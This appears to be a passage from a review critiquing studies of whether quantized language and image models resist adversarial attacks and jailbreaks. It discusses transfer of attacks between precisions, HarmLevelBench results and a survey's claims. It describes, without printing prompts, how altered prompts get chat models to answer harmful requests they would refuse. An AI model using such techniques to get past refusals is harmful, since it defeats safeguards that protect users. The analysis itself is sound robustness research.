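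Accuracy averaged 7% for the originals and 25% for the 8-bit copies across both models, two datasets and the three attacks. Neshaei and colleagues conclude that quantization makes the models more robust, and does so better than adversarial training. But they tested the copies on sentences designed to fool the originals, so they measured imperfect transfer. The attacks also stop soon after the label flips, so the sentences only just fool the originals. The paper doesn't include an attack run directly on the 8-bit copies, which would show whether they are harder to fool.

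For chat models, researchers test whether an altered prompt gets the model to answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. *HarmLevelBench* (Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2024) makes the most direct comparison, and its results follow the same pattern as the image studies. By human ratings, automated attacks developed on the original model generally succeeded less often on two quantized versions of it. Most of the attacks did better when the researchers ran them directly on one of the quantized versions than when they transferred them from the original model.

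The comparison covers 56 questions and one model, which is now old. The human ratings and the automated scoring disagreed about some attacks. Belkhiter and colleagues accurately describe the result as greater robustness to transferred attacks, but an attacker who has the quantized model doesn't need to transfer attacks from another model.

Two other studies searched for prompts whose effect depends on the model's precision. Wang and colleagues found that some inputs succeed only in the first of two 16-bit formats and others only in the second. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) found an input that affected a 4-bit model more than its BF16 original, but the effect was modest. They tested one model family and didn't look for inputs that affect only the original. Such searches prove that these differences exist, but they don't show how often an ordinary attack carries over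 between precisions, because they select for inputs that don't.

In *Smaller = Weaker?*, Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared how quantized and original code-writing models respond to edited prompts. They capitalized letters, swapped in synonyms, or translated the prompt into German and back. They did not optimize these edits against a model at any precision, so the study measures sensitivity to wording, not whether attacks transfer between precisions. The quantized model was more robust in 51.59% of the experiments and the original in 42.86%.

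Their measure may favour the quantized models, because a model that starts with lower accuracy has fewer percentage points to lose. It divides the original model's loss of accuracy, in percentage points, by the quantized model's loss. If the original falls from 50% to 40% and the quantized model from 40% to 32%, both lose a fifth of their accuracy, but the ratio is 10/8 = 1.25, so the quantized model counts as more robust.

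### Are quantized language models easier targets?

In *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, a survey from July 2026, Huang, Li and colleagues claim that attacks made on a full-precision stand-in are often more successful against quantized targets than against unquantized ones. They reason that the stand-in's gradients are smooth and roughly match the quantized model's.

For transfer attacks, the survey cites only the Quantization Aware Attack paper by Yang and colleagues, which is about image classifiers. That paper recommends using a low-bit network as the source of the attack, which is nearly the reverse of the survey's set-up. Its results only partly support the survey's claim, because attacks from a full-precision network did better on low-bit versions of another architecture but worse on low-bit versions of the same one. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that earlier studies found poor transfer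 between bit widths.

In the survey's own experiment, Huang, Li and colleagues gave ten harmful prompts to each of six small language models, in what they call full precision and in 4-bit form, and counted refusals. The experiment didn't measure transfer. With 4-bit weights, two models refused one more prompt, one refused one fewer, and three showed no change. One of those three appears, from its name and identical memory use, to have been a 4-bit model in both conditions, so only five comparisons are informative. With ten prompts per model, a difference of one could easily be chance.

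The closest measurements, from Neshaei's and Belkhiter's studies, suggest the opposite of the survey's claim, since transferred attacks did worse on the quantized versions. They don't refute the claim, though, because the attacks had been optimized against the full-precision model. A fair test would use inputs crafted on a third model and compare their effect on the full-precision and quantized versions of the same target. None of these studies does that for language models.
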